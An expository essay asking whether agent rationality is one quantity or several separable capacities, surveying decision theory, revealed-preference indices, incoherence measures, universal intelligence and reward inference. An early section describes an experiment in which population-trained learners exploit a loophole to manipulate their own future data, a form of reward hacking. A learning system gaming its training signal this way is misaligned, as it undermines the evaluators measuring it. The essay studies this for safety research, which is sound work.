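# Whether the Rationality of Agents Is One Dimension or Several Separable Capacities

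## The question and the concepts it needs

Agentic rationality is how well an agent forms beliefs, makes plans and acts so as to achieve its goals. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, and people commonly call one agent more rational than another, as if rationality were a single quantity. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked whether systems that grow more intelligent also grow more "rational", by which he meant "consequentialist" or "agenty". The convergent rationality thesis is the claim that AI systems tend to become more rational in this sense as they become more capable. When the researcher Rohin Shah summarised the thesis as a claim about what AI systems must become, Krueger thought "must" was too strong. He preferred to write that unbounded increases in capability drive unbounded increases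 in rationality, and added that there were probably several versions of the thesis that nobody had yet distinguished.

Krueger suspected that the strong form of the thesis was wrong, and he explained why with an analogy from set theory. Repeatedly adding one to a finite number never reaches ω, the first number beyond all the finite ones. Likewise, an agent might keep improving its own reasoning without crossing certain limits, so that only an agent already at "level ω" could reach level ω + 1. He then conceded that rationality is probably "not uni-dimensional", but said he would continue writing as if it were. The concession matters to the analogy because ranking agents by level requires a single scale. If there are several capacities, an agent may be past the limit on one and short of it on another.

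Krueger's main example is a supervised learner, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Suppose it sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its designers score it by its accuracy on a test set. Some photographs are too blurred to classify reliably, so even the best possible predictor makes mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error rate. But if the test set contained only cats, a program that always answered "cat" would be right every time. A learner that chose its actions for their effect on accuracy would therefore alter the test data if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary supervised learners do not do this even when they have the opportunity. The strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and enough pressure from training.

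One researcher's experience is thin evidence, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) later tested a simple version of the situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their program had to predict two random quantities that each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. The experimenters added a loophole: a guess above 0.5 for one quantity stopped the other from varying on the next round, which made it easier to predict. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts them to reduce the current error, almost never used the loophole. The experimenters then kept the same measure of error but added an outer process that trained a population of programs this way side by side and at intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often sacrificed accuracy on the current round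 to make later rounds easier. Whether a learner will try to influence its own data therefore depends on the training method as well as the score.

### The parts of an agent

There are several possible reasons why the ordinary learner leaves the test data alone. It may have no goal of scoring well, since accuracy is only the measure its designers use. It may have no beliefs about where test data come from, or it may have such beliefs but never search for a way to use them. The description "not rational enough" fits all of these cases, so it does not distinguish between them.

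Making a cup of tea involves the same parts. The goal is a hot cup of tea. The beliefs include that the kettle works and that there is milk in the fridge. Planning turns the goal and beliefs into a sequence of steps (fill the kettle, boil it, pour, wait, take out the bag, add the milk), and execution is carrying them out. Any of these can go wrong while the others are fine. Someone who wrongly believes the kettle is plugged in can have a good plan and still end up with cold water. Someone with true beliefs can plan poorly and boil the water before checking whether there is any tea. Pouring the milk into the sugar bowl is a failure of execution. Someone who goes to the sink to fill the kettle and ends up scrubbing the sink has lost track of the goal.

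The tea-making example illustrates two more capacities. One is belief updating, as when the kettle's light stays off and the tea-maker concludes that the socket is dead. The other is goal-directedness, which is how fully an agent uses the abilities it has. A host who can make excellent tea but drops a bag into lukewarm water for a guest he dislikes is not fully using his ability.

The distinction between goals and beliefs matters in practice for machines. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Whether goals and beliefs are enough to make an agent is an older question. Donald Davidson's early view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, was that having an intention consists in having a suitable desire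 and a suitable belief, such as wanting tea and thinking that boiling water is the way to get it. Most philosophers of action now reject that reduction. They hold, with Michael Bratman among others, that intentions play a distinct role in long-term planning and in starting and guiding an action. If they are right, the list of concepts needs to include plans and their execution as well as beliefs and desires.

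Researchers who evaluate AI agents divide these capacities differently again. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes a profile, meaning a separate score for each capacity with no rule for adding them up. Its five scores cover handling context, handling the history of an interaction, handling different kinds of input, revising course within a session, and knowing one's own state. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) splits goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation, and treats the stability of goals as part of intentionality. Neither list is evidence that the capacities it names are independent.

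### Expected utility

Decision theory brings goals and beliefs together in one formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes the expected utility of an act *A* like this:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *U*(*o*) is a number for how much the agent values outcome *o*, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *A*, and the sum runs over *O*, the set of all possible outcomes. The formula multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability given the act, then adds up the results. According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total.

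Suppose a tea-drinker thinks it 60 per cent likely that her milk is sour. She values black tea at 5, tea with fresh milk at 10 and tea with sour milk at 0. Adding milk scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and black tea scores 5, so she should leave the milk out. (The numbers come from the encyclopedia's example about whether to carry an umbrella.) Her beliefs enter the calculation through *P*. If she sniffs the carton and lowers the probability of sour milk to 20 per cent, adding milk scores 8, so she should add it. Her goals enter through *U*, which reflects how strongly she prefers each outcome as well as how she ranks them. With the probability of sour milk back at 60 per cent, suppose she values black tea at 4, tea with sour milk at 2 and tea with fresh milk at 8. Her ranking is the same, but adding milk now scores 4.4 and black tea scores 4, so she should add the milk.

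The formula has no term for planning. It compares acts that have already been listed, and in a task with many steps, listing them is much of the work, since even seven steps can be ordered in 5,040 ways. It also leaves out execution. A clumsy person can allow for spills by lowering the probability of pouring a full cup, but this doesn't make them pour any better. Finally, the formula uses *P* and *U* as they are at the moment of choice. It doesn't specify how *P* should change with new evidence or whether *U* will be the same tomorrow, so an agent could maximise expected utility at every moment while learning badly from experience and switching from one goal to another.

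Philosophers also disagree about what *P* and *U* are. A companion entry on rival theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and the rule that combines them. Realists take the utility function to measure something in the agent, such as strength of desire. Formalists take it to be a convenient way of representing preferences. They can appeal to a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility for some *U* and some *P*. A realist who asks whether an agent has clear goals and poor beliefs is therefore asking about two things inside it. The meaning of the question is less clear for a formalist, who treats goals and beliefs as two parts of a description of the agent's choices.

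### Consequentialist behaviour

Consequentialist behaviour is choosing actions because of their expected outcomes, so that the choice changes when the expected outcomes change. In an example from Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, you go to the airport because you want to be in Oxford later, not because you like airports. This already requires several of the tea-maker's parts, since the agent has to forecast what each option would lead to, prefer some outcomes to others, and act on the comparison.

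A system can produce a good result without being an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the firm learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, it is likely to set a different price, whereas the rock would stay the same if the pipe were widened.

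Some systems fall in between, and Arbital calls them pseudoconsequentialist. Natural selection forecasts nothing. It preserves what has worked before, and this has produced spiders whose webs catch prey. The difference from forecasting shows when circumstances change, as when humans took up birth control and genes that earlier conditions had favoured did not adjust at once. The population training in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues looks like another case. It kept whichever programs had scored well, and no part of it needed to predict that a high guess now would make the next round easier.

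Consequentialist behaviour is a way of choosing acts, whereas consequentialism is a moral theory about which acts are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes it as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences. A burglar who watches a house for a week to learn when it is empty behaves in a consequentialist way but need not hold any moral theory, and a convinced utilitarian may keep a promise out of habit, without weighing the consequences.

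### What "separable" means

People who disagree about whether two capacities are separable may be answering different questions. The word has at least three senses here:

- Separable by design: someone could build an agent that has one capacity without the other.
- Separable statistically: across existing agents, a high score on one capacity says little about the score on the other.
- Separable causally: an intervention can change one capacity in an agent and leave the other as it was.

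In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate aims could be. He is explicit that this concerns logical possibility, and that engineers might find a given combination hard to build. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. The thesis separates these skills from goals but does not separate the skills from one another.

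Krueger's post uses two of the senses. He is talking about design when he says that rationality is more or less a design choice, since engineers can build agents that are short-sighted or have flawed models of the world. His impression that intelligence and rationality are only loosely correlated is a statistical claim, which no argument about what engineers could build would establish.

Another question is whether the capacities develop at different rates, in a child or over successive generations of AI models. A chess program shows how the answers to these questions can differ. It looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions it reaches. Suppose that, among the programs on sale, those that look furthest ahead also judge best, because the richer firms work hard on both. The two capacities are then not statistically separable. They are still separable by design, because an engineer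 could build a program that judges well but looks only one move ahead. They are also causally separable, because a user could halve the search depth in the settings without changing how the program judges any position. If faster chips deepen the search every year, while the judging improves only when somebody has a good idea, the two capacities grow at different rates even though the same programs remain the best at both.

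The reverse happens too: two skills may be unrelated across people and still both suffer from one sleepless night.

Comparing rates requires more informative scores than comparing ranks does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, on which only the order of the numbers matters. If planning and updating scores are both of this kind, it is meaningless to say that one has grown twice as fast as the other.

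### Why the answer is in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "rational" means. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the word's use across four disciplines and found no unified definition of a rational agent in AI. Philosophers distinguish epistemic rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns actions. Economists tend to mean consistency. Some AI researchers equate rationality with intelligence, while psychologists distinguish the two. The meaning was also disputed in the comments on Krueger's post, where Shah read "rational" as goal-directed, and later as competently goal-directed. Krueger replied that goal-directedness was probably only one component. He would not call an agent highly rational if it could consider only a narrow range of hypotheses about the world, even if it pursued a goal with superhuman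 skill.

The rest of the disagreement is about prediction. If rationality is one quantity, a system that is highly rational in one respect is highly rational in the others, and an analyst can model any sufficiently capable system as a rational agent throughout. Such a system would find the loophole in its test data and others that nobody had thought of. Krueger notes that the thesis, if true, supports modelling advanced AI systems as rational agents. It would also cast doubt on one approach to safety, building systems that are intelligent but deliberately limited, for instance by having them optimise only the current step.

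If rationality is several separable capacities, the model fails wherever one of them is weak, and an agent that plans well may still have unstable goals or unsound beliefs. A middle position is that the capacities are distinct but rise together so reliably that a single number is enough for most purposes. When Krueger wrote, he counted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, among the strong believers in convergent rationality, while many machine-learning researchers thought the idea was a confusion that came partly from anthropomorphism. In conversations with both groups, he had found few concrete disagreements that did not come down to values, timelines or intuition.

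## Measures that give rationality a single number

A scalar measure of rationality gives each agent one number and so ranks all agents in one order. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, so anyone who holds that a single number is enough for most purposes has to say which one. The measures are based on different evidence: choices between options of known value, purchases at known prices, stated probabilities, or rewards earned in many environments.

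### Inverse temperature

Researchers who infer people's goals from their choices have to allow for mistakes. They usually do so with the Boltzmann choice rule, under which an agent is more likely to take an action the more valuable it is:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(a'))}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow values. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the "rationality constant" because choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and approach optimality as β grows without limit.

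Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 8 and 6. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the better action are *e*² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent takes it about 88 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3, 99.8 per cent. To measure β, a researcher takes the values as given and finds the β that makes the observed choices most probable. An agent that took the better action 88 times in 100 would get a β of about 1.

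The Boltzmann rule has some theoretical justification. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes earlier work on an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for investigating them. The rule is the best policy for such an agent, and β reflects how much energy it can spend.

But β does not show why the other 12 choices went wrong. The agent may have misjudged the values, pressed the wrong button or briefly wanted something else. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) acknowledge this about their own use of β. They also fitted four other parameters: how steeply the agent discounts later rewards, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. When they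 applied the model to three language models playing games about shared resources, it predicted unseen choices better than restricted versions did.

Lapses show why the extra parameters help. An agent that chooses at random 24 per cent of the time, and otherwise always takes the better action, is right 88 per cent of the time whatever the two actions are worth. An agent with β = 1 is also right 88 per cent of the time when the actions differ in value by 2, but 99.8 per cent of the time when they are worth 8 and 2. A researcher who offers only a pair that differs by 2 can't tell these agents apart.

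Systematic errors are a worse problem. Suppose the action worth 8 yields its reward later, and a short-sighted agent always takes the one worth 6. Because β cannot be negative, the best-fitting value is zero, the same as for an agent that chooses by tossing a coin, even though the short-sighted agent is perfectly predictable. *Human irrationality* represents short-sightedness and loss aversion by changing other parts of the agent's calculation.

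Comparing the β of two agents also requires a common scale of value. If the actions are worth 16 and 12 and β is 0.5, the agent again takes the better one 88 per cent of the time, because only β multiplied by the difference in value affects the odds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods for training AI systems on people's judgments, notes that nobody can identify β without a reward function to calibrate it against. Even then, a person's β may not be constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets it vary between judgments, according to how reliable each is likely to be.

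### Afriat's index

Using the inverse temperature requires knowing the agent's values in advance. Economists who study revealed preference ask instead whether any set of values would explain what the agent bought. In their terms, buying a bundle of goods reveals a preference for it over any other bundle the agent could have afforded. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out cycles: if a chain of such preferences leads from bundle *x* to bundle *y*, the agent must not have bought *y* when *x* was strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function makes each one the best the agent could afford.

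Suppose a shopper spends 10 euros a week on apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs 2 euros and a loaf costs 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. The second week's bundle would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 euros in the first week, and the first week's bundle would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 euros in the second. Each week she could have bought the other week's bundle and had 2 euros left for more food. If she always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of bundles can explain both purchases.

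Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is. It shrinks the budgets used in the comparisons by a factor *e*, so that a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles costing at most *e* times what the agent spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the conflicts disappear. If the shopper's budget is shrunk to anything below 8 euros, she could not have afforded either bundle when she bought the other, so her index is 0.8.

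A change of goal would produce these purchases even if she bought exactly what she wanted each week. Suppose that in the first week she wants to spend 80 per cent of her money on apples, so she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. By the second week her tastes have changed and she wants to spend 80 per cent on bread, so she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves.

A slip in calculation would produce the same purchases. Suppose she wants to spend 80 per cent on apples in both weeks. In the second week she should buy 8 apples and 1 loaf, but she mixes up the two amounts and spends 2 euros on apples and 8 on bread. The index is again 0.8, and no other measure that uses only prices and purchases can distinguish this slip from a change in preferences. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that an explanation by changing preferences relies on something unobservable, whereas a description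 of cost inefficiency relies only on observables. That is a reason to report the inefficiency, but it is not evidence that the shopper made a mistake.

Many empirical papers would say that a consumer with a Critical Cost Efficiency Index of 0.8 wasted 20 per cent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that "waste" implies a level of welfare she could have reached for less, when no utility function fits her choices. He prefers the interpretation in Polisson and Quah (2024), *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, that for some utility function, she could not have done better at any purchase while spending 20 per cent less. Polisson and Quah also note that the index is only one way to combine the efficiencies of individual purchases into a single score.

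Other indices combine the conflicts differently. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that together satisfy the axiom. The money-pump index is the share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the conflicts, so a higher score is worse.

Echenique gives an example that shows how much the choice of index matters. Alice and Bob each make ten purchases, and each has two sets of tastes, one favouring each of two goods. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice's preferences are plainly more stable, but Afriat's index is 0.8 for both. Working out the other indices for the same purchases gives this:

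| | Afriat's index | Houtman–Maks index | Money-pump index (average per conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 30% |
| Bob | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30% |

The Houtman–Maks index separates Alice from Bob, because removing every conflict requires dropping only one of Alice's purchases but five of Bob's. But it counts a conflict over one cent the same as a conflict over half the budget. It also depends on the number of purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that with *N* purchases the index can fall as low as 1/*N*. The shopper's 0.5 is therefore the lowest possible score for two purchases, while Bob's 0.5 is well above the minimum of 0.1 for ten.

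In another of Echenique's examples, Afriat's index ranks agents in the wrong order. As the distance between an agent's two sets of tastes grows from 1 to about 1.4, the index rises from about 0.42 to 0.5, so the less stable agent looks more rational. He recommends reporting several measures and suggests that irrationality may be too varied for any single index to measure.

Even on a single index, a person's score may depend on the kind of choice being measured. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the consistency of 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The same people then made 22 investment decisions in an experiment. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four indices. Scores on different experimental tasks were moderately correlated, however, so the indices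 do measure something that carries over between those tasks.

Researchers have also applied the index to language models. In an early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. Its average scores in four kinds of decision were between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. When the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the model's averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, a larger drop than people showed.

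Later results depend just as much on the setting. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports a 2025 finding that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert makes its choices substantially less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with people and found that Llama did worse than people on decisions about risk, while Qwen did better on decisions about sharing. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things. The difference between the prices stated for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers.

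### Incoherent probabilities

A similar idea gives a score to beliefs. An agent's credences, or degrees of belief, are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent, which is a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that is certain to lose money. (Error-incoherence, which concerns variation between a model's repeated attempts, is a separate matter.)

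Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays 1 euro if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays 1.20 euros, gets 1 euro back whatever the weather, and loses 20 cents.

Larger bets would increase her loss without making her any less coherent, so the measure has to divide the loss by the size of the bets. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) consider several ways to do this. Dividing by the sum of the stakes, here 2 euros, gives a rate of incoherence of 0.1. Dividing by the largest single stake, here 1 euro, gives 0.2.

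The choice of what to divide the loss by can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second person thinks that tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry, and gives each a probability of 0.42. The three tickets cost 1.26 euros and pay 1 euro, so the loss is 26 cents. This is about 0.087 of the sum of the stakes, which makes the second person less incoherent than the first, but 0.26 of the largest stake, which makes the second person more incoherent.

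Another approach measures how far the credences are from the nearest coherent ones. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes two popular distances, squared Euclidean distance and a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squares of the changes needed. The first person would have to move two credences by 0.1 each, which gives a distance of 0.02, and the second would have to move three by about 0.087 each, which gives about 0.0225. By this distance the second person is more incoherent, which matches the result from using the largest stake but not the result from using the sum.

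Some normalisations give equal scores to very different losses, which can look absurd. Schervish and colleagues consider an agent that offers too much for something whose value is certain. If one buyer offers 11 euros for a ten-euro note and another offers 50, they are certain to lose 1 euro and 40 euros. Dividing each loss by the most that buyer could lose gives both a score of 1, because the certain loss is also the largest possible loss. Dividing by the number of notes gives scores of 1 and 40.

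In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Julia Staffel (2015) reviewed Dutch-book measures, distance measures, and a qualitative approach that looks for coherent subsets of the credences. She argued that one Dutch-book measure and a matching distance measure best capture overall incoherence. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, Glauber De Bona and Staffel (2017) showed that, for suitable pairs of incoherence and accuracy measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make credences more accurate.

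These measures leave out how well the credences fit the evidence. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses someone who knows that a coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time, but gives both heads and tails a credence of 0.2. This person faces a certain loss of 0.3 per unit staked. Moving both credences to 0.5 would remove the loss but replace a correct credence in heads with a wrong one.

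Konek then offers him a choice. One option pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the other costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Under the coin's real bias, their expected payoffs are 3.8 and 4.6. The credence of 0.2 in heads would lead him to the better option, but the credence of 0.2 in tails would lead him to the worse one, so Konek scores each separately as a guide to action and adds the results. The original pair scores 4.6 + 3.8 = 8.4. The coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5 scores only 7.6, because both credences now lead to the worse option. The correct pair, 0.2 and 0.8, scores 9.2. Becoming perfectly coherent can therefore make someone a worse decision-maker. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be coherent, but the forecaster's beliefs are much better to act on.

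### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that takes in everything an agent does. After surveying some 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

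where *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 6 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/64. One agent earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, for a score of about 0.114. Another earns 0.7 and 1.0, for a score of about 0.103. The first agent ranks higher even though it fails almost completely in the complex environment.

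A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language where the same two environments take 5 and 4 bits, the scores are about 0.034 and 0.084, and the second agent ranks higher. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) notes that choosing the reference machine, which corresponds to the language, is far from trivial. It treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one of a family of measures that weight environments differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight.

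*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that the measure is only a theoretical definition, so testers need an approximation to evaluate real agents.

Legg and Hutter's measure deliberately leaves out the separate capacities. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and learning, not as the possession of any particular set of them. An agent that learns slowly but plans very well could therefore get the same score as one that learns quickly but plans badly. The measure also leaves out goal stability, because the environment supplies the reward and the score doesn't depend on whether the agent would have kept a goal of its own.

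### From a profile to a ranking

A profile ranks one agent above another, whatever the capacities are for, if the first agent scores at least as high on every capacity and higher on at least one. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs of agents unranked. Suppose three assistants are scored on belief updating and planning. Ada scores 8 for belief updating and 6 for planning, Ben scores 5 and 5, and Cleo scores 4 and 9. Ada ranks above Ben, but Cleo can't be ranked against either of them.

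Which assistant scores higher depends on how the capacities are weighted. Ada beats Cleo by 14 to 13 if updating and planning count equally, but Cleo beats Ada by 22 to 20 if planning counts double. The assistants are the same in both cases, so the reason for choosing one set of weights has to come from the job. For example, updating matters most in weather forecasting, while planning matters more in organising a house move.

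Whether scores should be added also depends on the purpose of the measure. Suppose a job succeeds only if the agent's beliefs, plan and execution are all sound, and the scores are the independent chances that each is sound. The chance of success is then the product of the scores. An agent scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a higher average than one scoring 0.6 on all three, but it succeeds about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent.

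There are several ideals of rationality, which complicates any attempt to avoid weights by measuring how far an agent falls short of the ideal. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish calculative rationality, which requires an agent to eventually reach the choice that was right when it started thinking, from bounded optimality, which requires it to do as well as possible with the computing power it has. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long meets the first standard but is useless in a game. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, adds that in some cases there is no fact about which of two imperfect agents is closer to the ideal until someone specifies features of the environment. For instance, success in the actual world and very similar situations might count for more than success in remote possibilities.

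How much information a single number loses depends on how strongly scores on the different capacities are correlated across agents. If the scores were independent and there were no ties, the chance that one of two random agents beat the other on all *k* capacities would be 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>, which is one half for two capacities and one in sixteen for five. If the scores rose and fell together, one agent would usually be ahead on everything, and almost any reasonable weights would produce nearly the same ranking.

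### The case for a single number

A crude measure of rationality can still predict other outcomes. Chen, Liu and colleagues found no link between consistency in shopping and consistency in investing, but they cite earlier studies that connect consistency in experiments to education, income and wealth. Andrews describes a 2025 study of language models as forecasters, in which the consistency of a model's probabilities predicted the accuracy of its forecasts. The researchers could compute consistency before any of the events had happened, which makes it useful even if nobody ultimately cares about consistency itself.

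The inverse temperature, β, is useful in the same way. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested how well a program could infer people's goals from simulated feedback under different assumed values of β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a high β assumes nearly perfect choices, so the program treats every mistake as strong evidence about what the person wants. Here a single rough allowance for error improves the inference without explaining where the errors come from.

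Single numbers also let researchers compare very different agents. Economists have tested the consistency of choices in children, adults, monkeys, rats, pigeons and language models, and these tests do not require a theory of how each agent decides. Single numbers are useful as summaries too. People follow AI progress through time horizons and benchmark indices because few would read a long table of scores for every new model.

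Training often needs a single number too, because a procedure that adjusts a model step by step needs a measure of whether each step improved it. Andrews proposes using one minus Afriat's index, or the size of the best Dutch book, as a penalty during training. Developers can compute both from the model's answers, without human labels. He warns that a model that incurs no penalty may still have a terrible utility function and terrible beliefs, so developers would need other training signals as well.

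## What behaviour reveals about goals, beliefs and planning

An agent that gets less reward than it could may be short-sighted, misinformed, fickle or careless, and its average reward doesn't show which. An observer can learn more by changing the agent's situation one feature at a time, but only by making some assumptions about what the agent wants.

### Four agents with the same score

Suppose option A pays 6 euros now. Option B pays 10 euros with probability 0.8, but the agent has to collect the money at a second step. B is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 euros on average, so an agent that wants as much money as possible should take B and collect. Each of these four agents has one fault:

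- The short-sighted agent ignores rewards that come later. It takes A and gets 6.
- The misinformed agent still believes that B pays with probability 0.5. It therefore values B at 5, takes A and gets 6.
- The fickle agent takes B, but a quarter of the time it loses interest before collecting. It doesn't foresee this when it chooses. It averages 0.75 × 8 = 6.
- The careless agent gets a quarter of its actions wrong at random. Sometimes it takes A by mistake, and sometimes it takes B and fails to collect. It averages 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 0.75 × 8 = 6.

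The scores all count money, which was the original goal, even on the occasions when the fickle agent has stopped caring about it.

An observer who sees the individual choices can already tell some of these agents apart. The fickle agent always starts with B, while the careless one does so three times in four. But the short-sighted and misinformed agents both take A every time. To distinguish them, the observer has to intervene:

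| | No intervention | Remove the delay | Supply the true probability | Restate the goal at step two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Misinformed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Fickle | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Careless | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |

Without the delay, B pays as soon as the agent chooses it. The short-sighted agent now takes the payment into account, and the fickle agent has no time to lose interest. The careless agent has only one action to get wrong, so it averages 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5. The misinformed agent still thinks B is worth 5. With the delay in place, restating the goal at step two helps only the fickle agent, because the short-sighted and misinformed agents never reach that step and the careless agent hasn't forgotten the goal.

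Removing the delay and restating the goal are enough to distinguish all four agents if each has only one fault. An agent that was both short-sighted and misinformed would score 6 under every intervention in the table. It would score 8 only if the observer both removed the delay and supplied the probability. Interventions can also have side effects. For example, hearing the probability might remind the fickle agent about the money.

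The table also assumes that all four agents want money over the whole task. In the discussion of convergent rationality, Krueger asked Rohin Shah about an AI system that looks only a hundred-millionth of a second ahead. Shah thought such a system could still be rational and competent, and just have preferences that seemed odd to him. He agreed that a system would be less rational if its horizon kept moving, so that it cared about the next five seconds and then, two seconds later, about the five seconds after that. By Shah's standard, the table's short-sighted agent may have no fault, because it may simply want money now.

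### Separating the planner from the reward

More observation would not settle that disagreement, according to a result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, which contains all the agent's skill and biases, turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The observer knows the policy completely and looks for a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π.

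The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme readings that fit any policy, and applied to the short-sighted agent they look like this:

- Fully rational: the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and it chooses the action with the highest reward. It wants to take A, and succeeds perfectly.
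- Purely reactive: every reward is zero, and the planner would return the same policy whatever the rewards were. The agent takes A in the way that a knee jerks when a doctor taps it.
- Anti-rational: the agent gets −1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else, and it chooses the action with the lowest reward. It hates taking A, and always does what it hates most.

All three readings predict the same action in every situation, but they differ on what would help the agent. On the first reading a helper should offer it A, on the second nothing makes any difference to it, and on the third the helper should keep A away from it.

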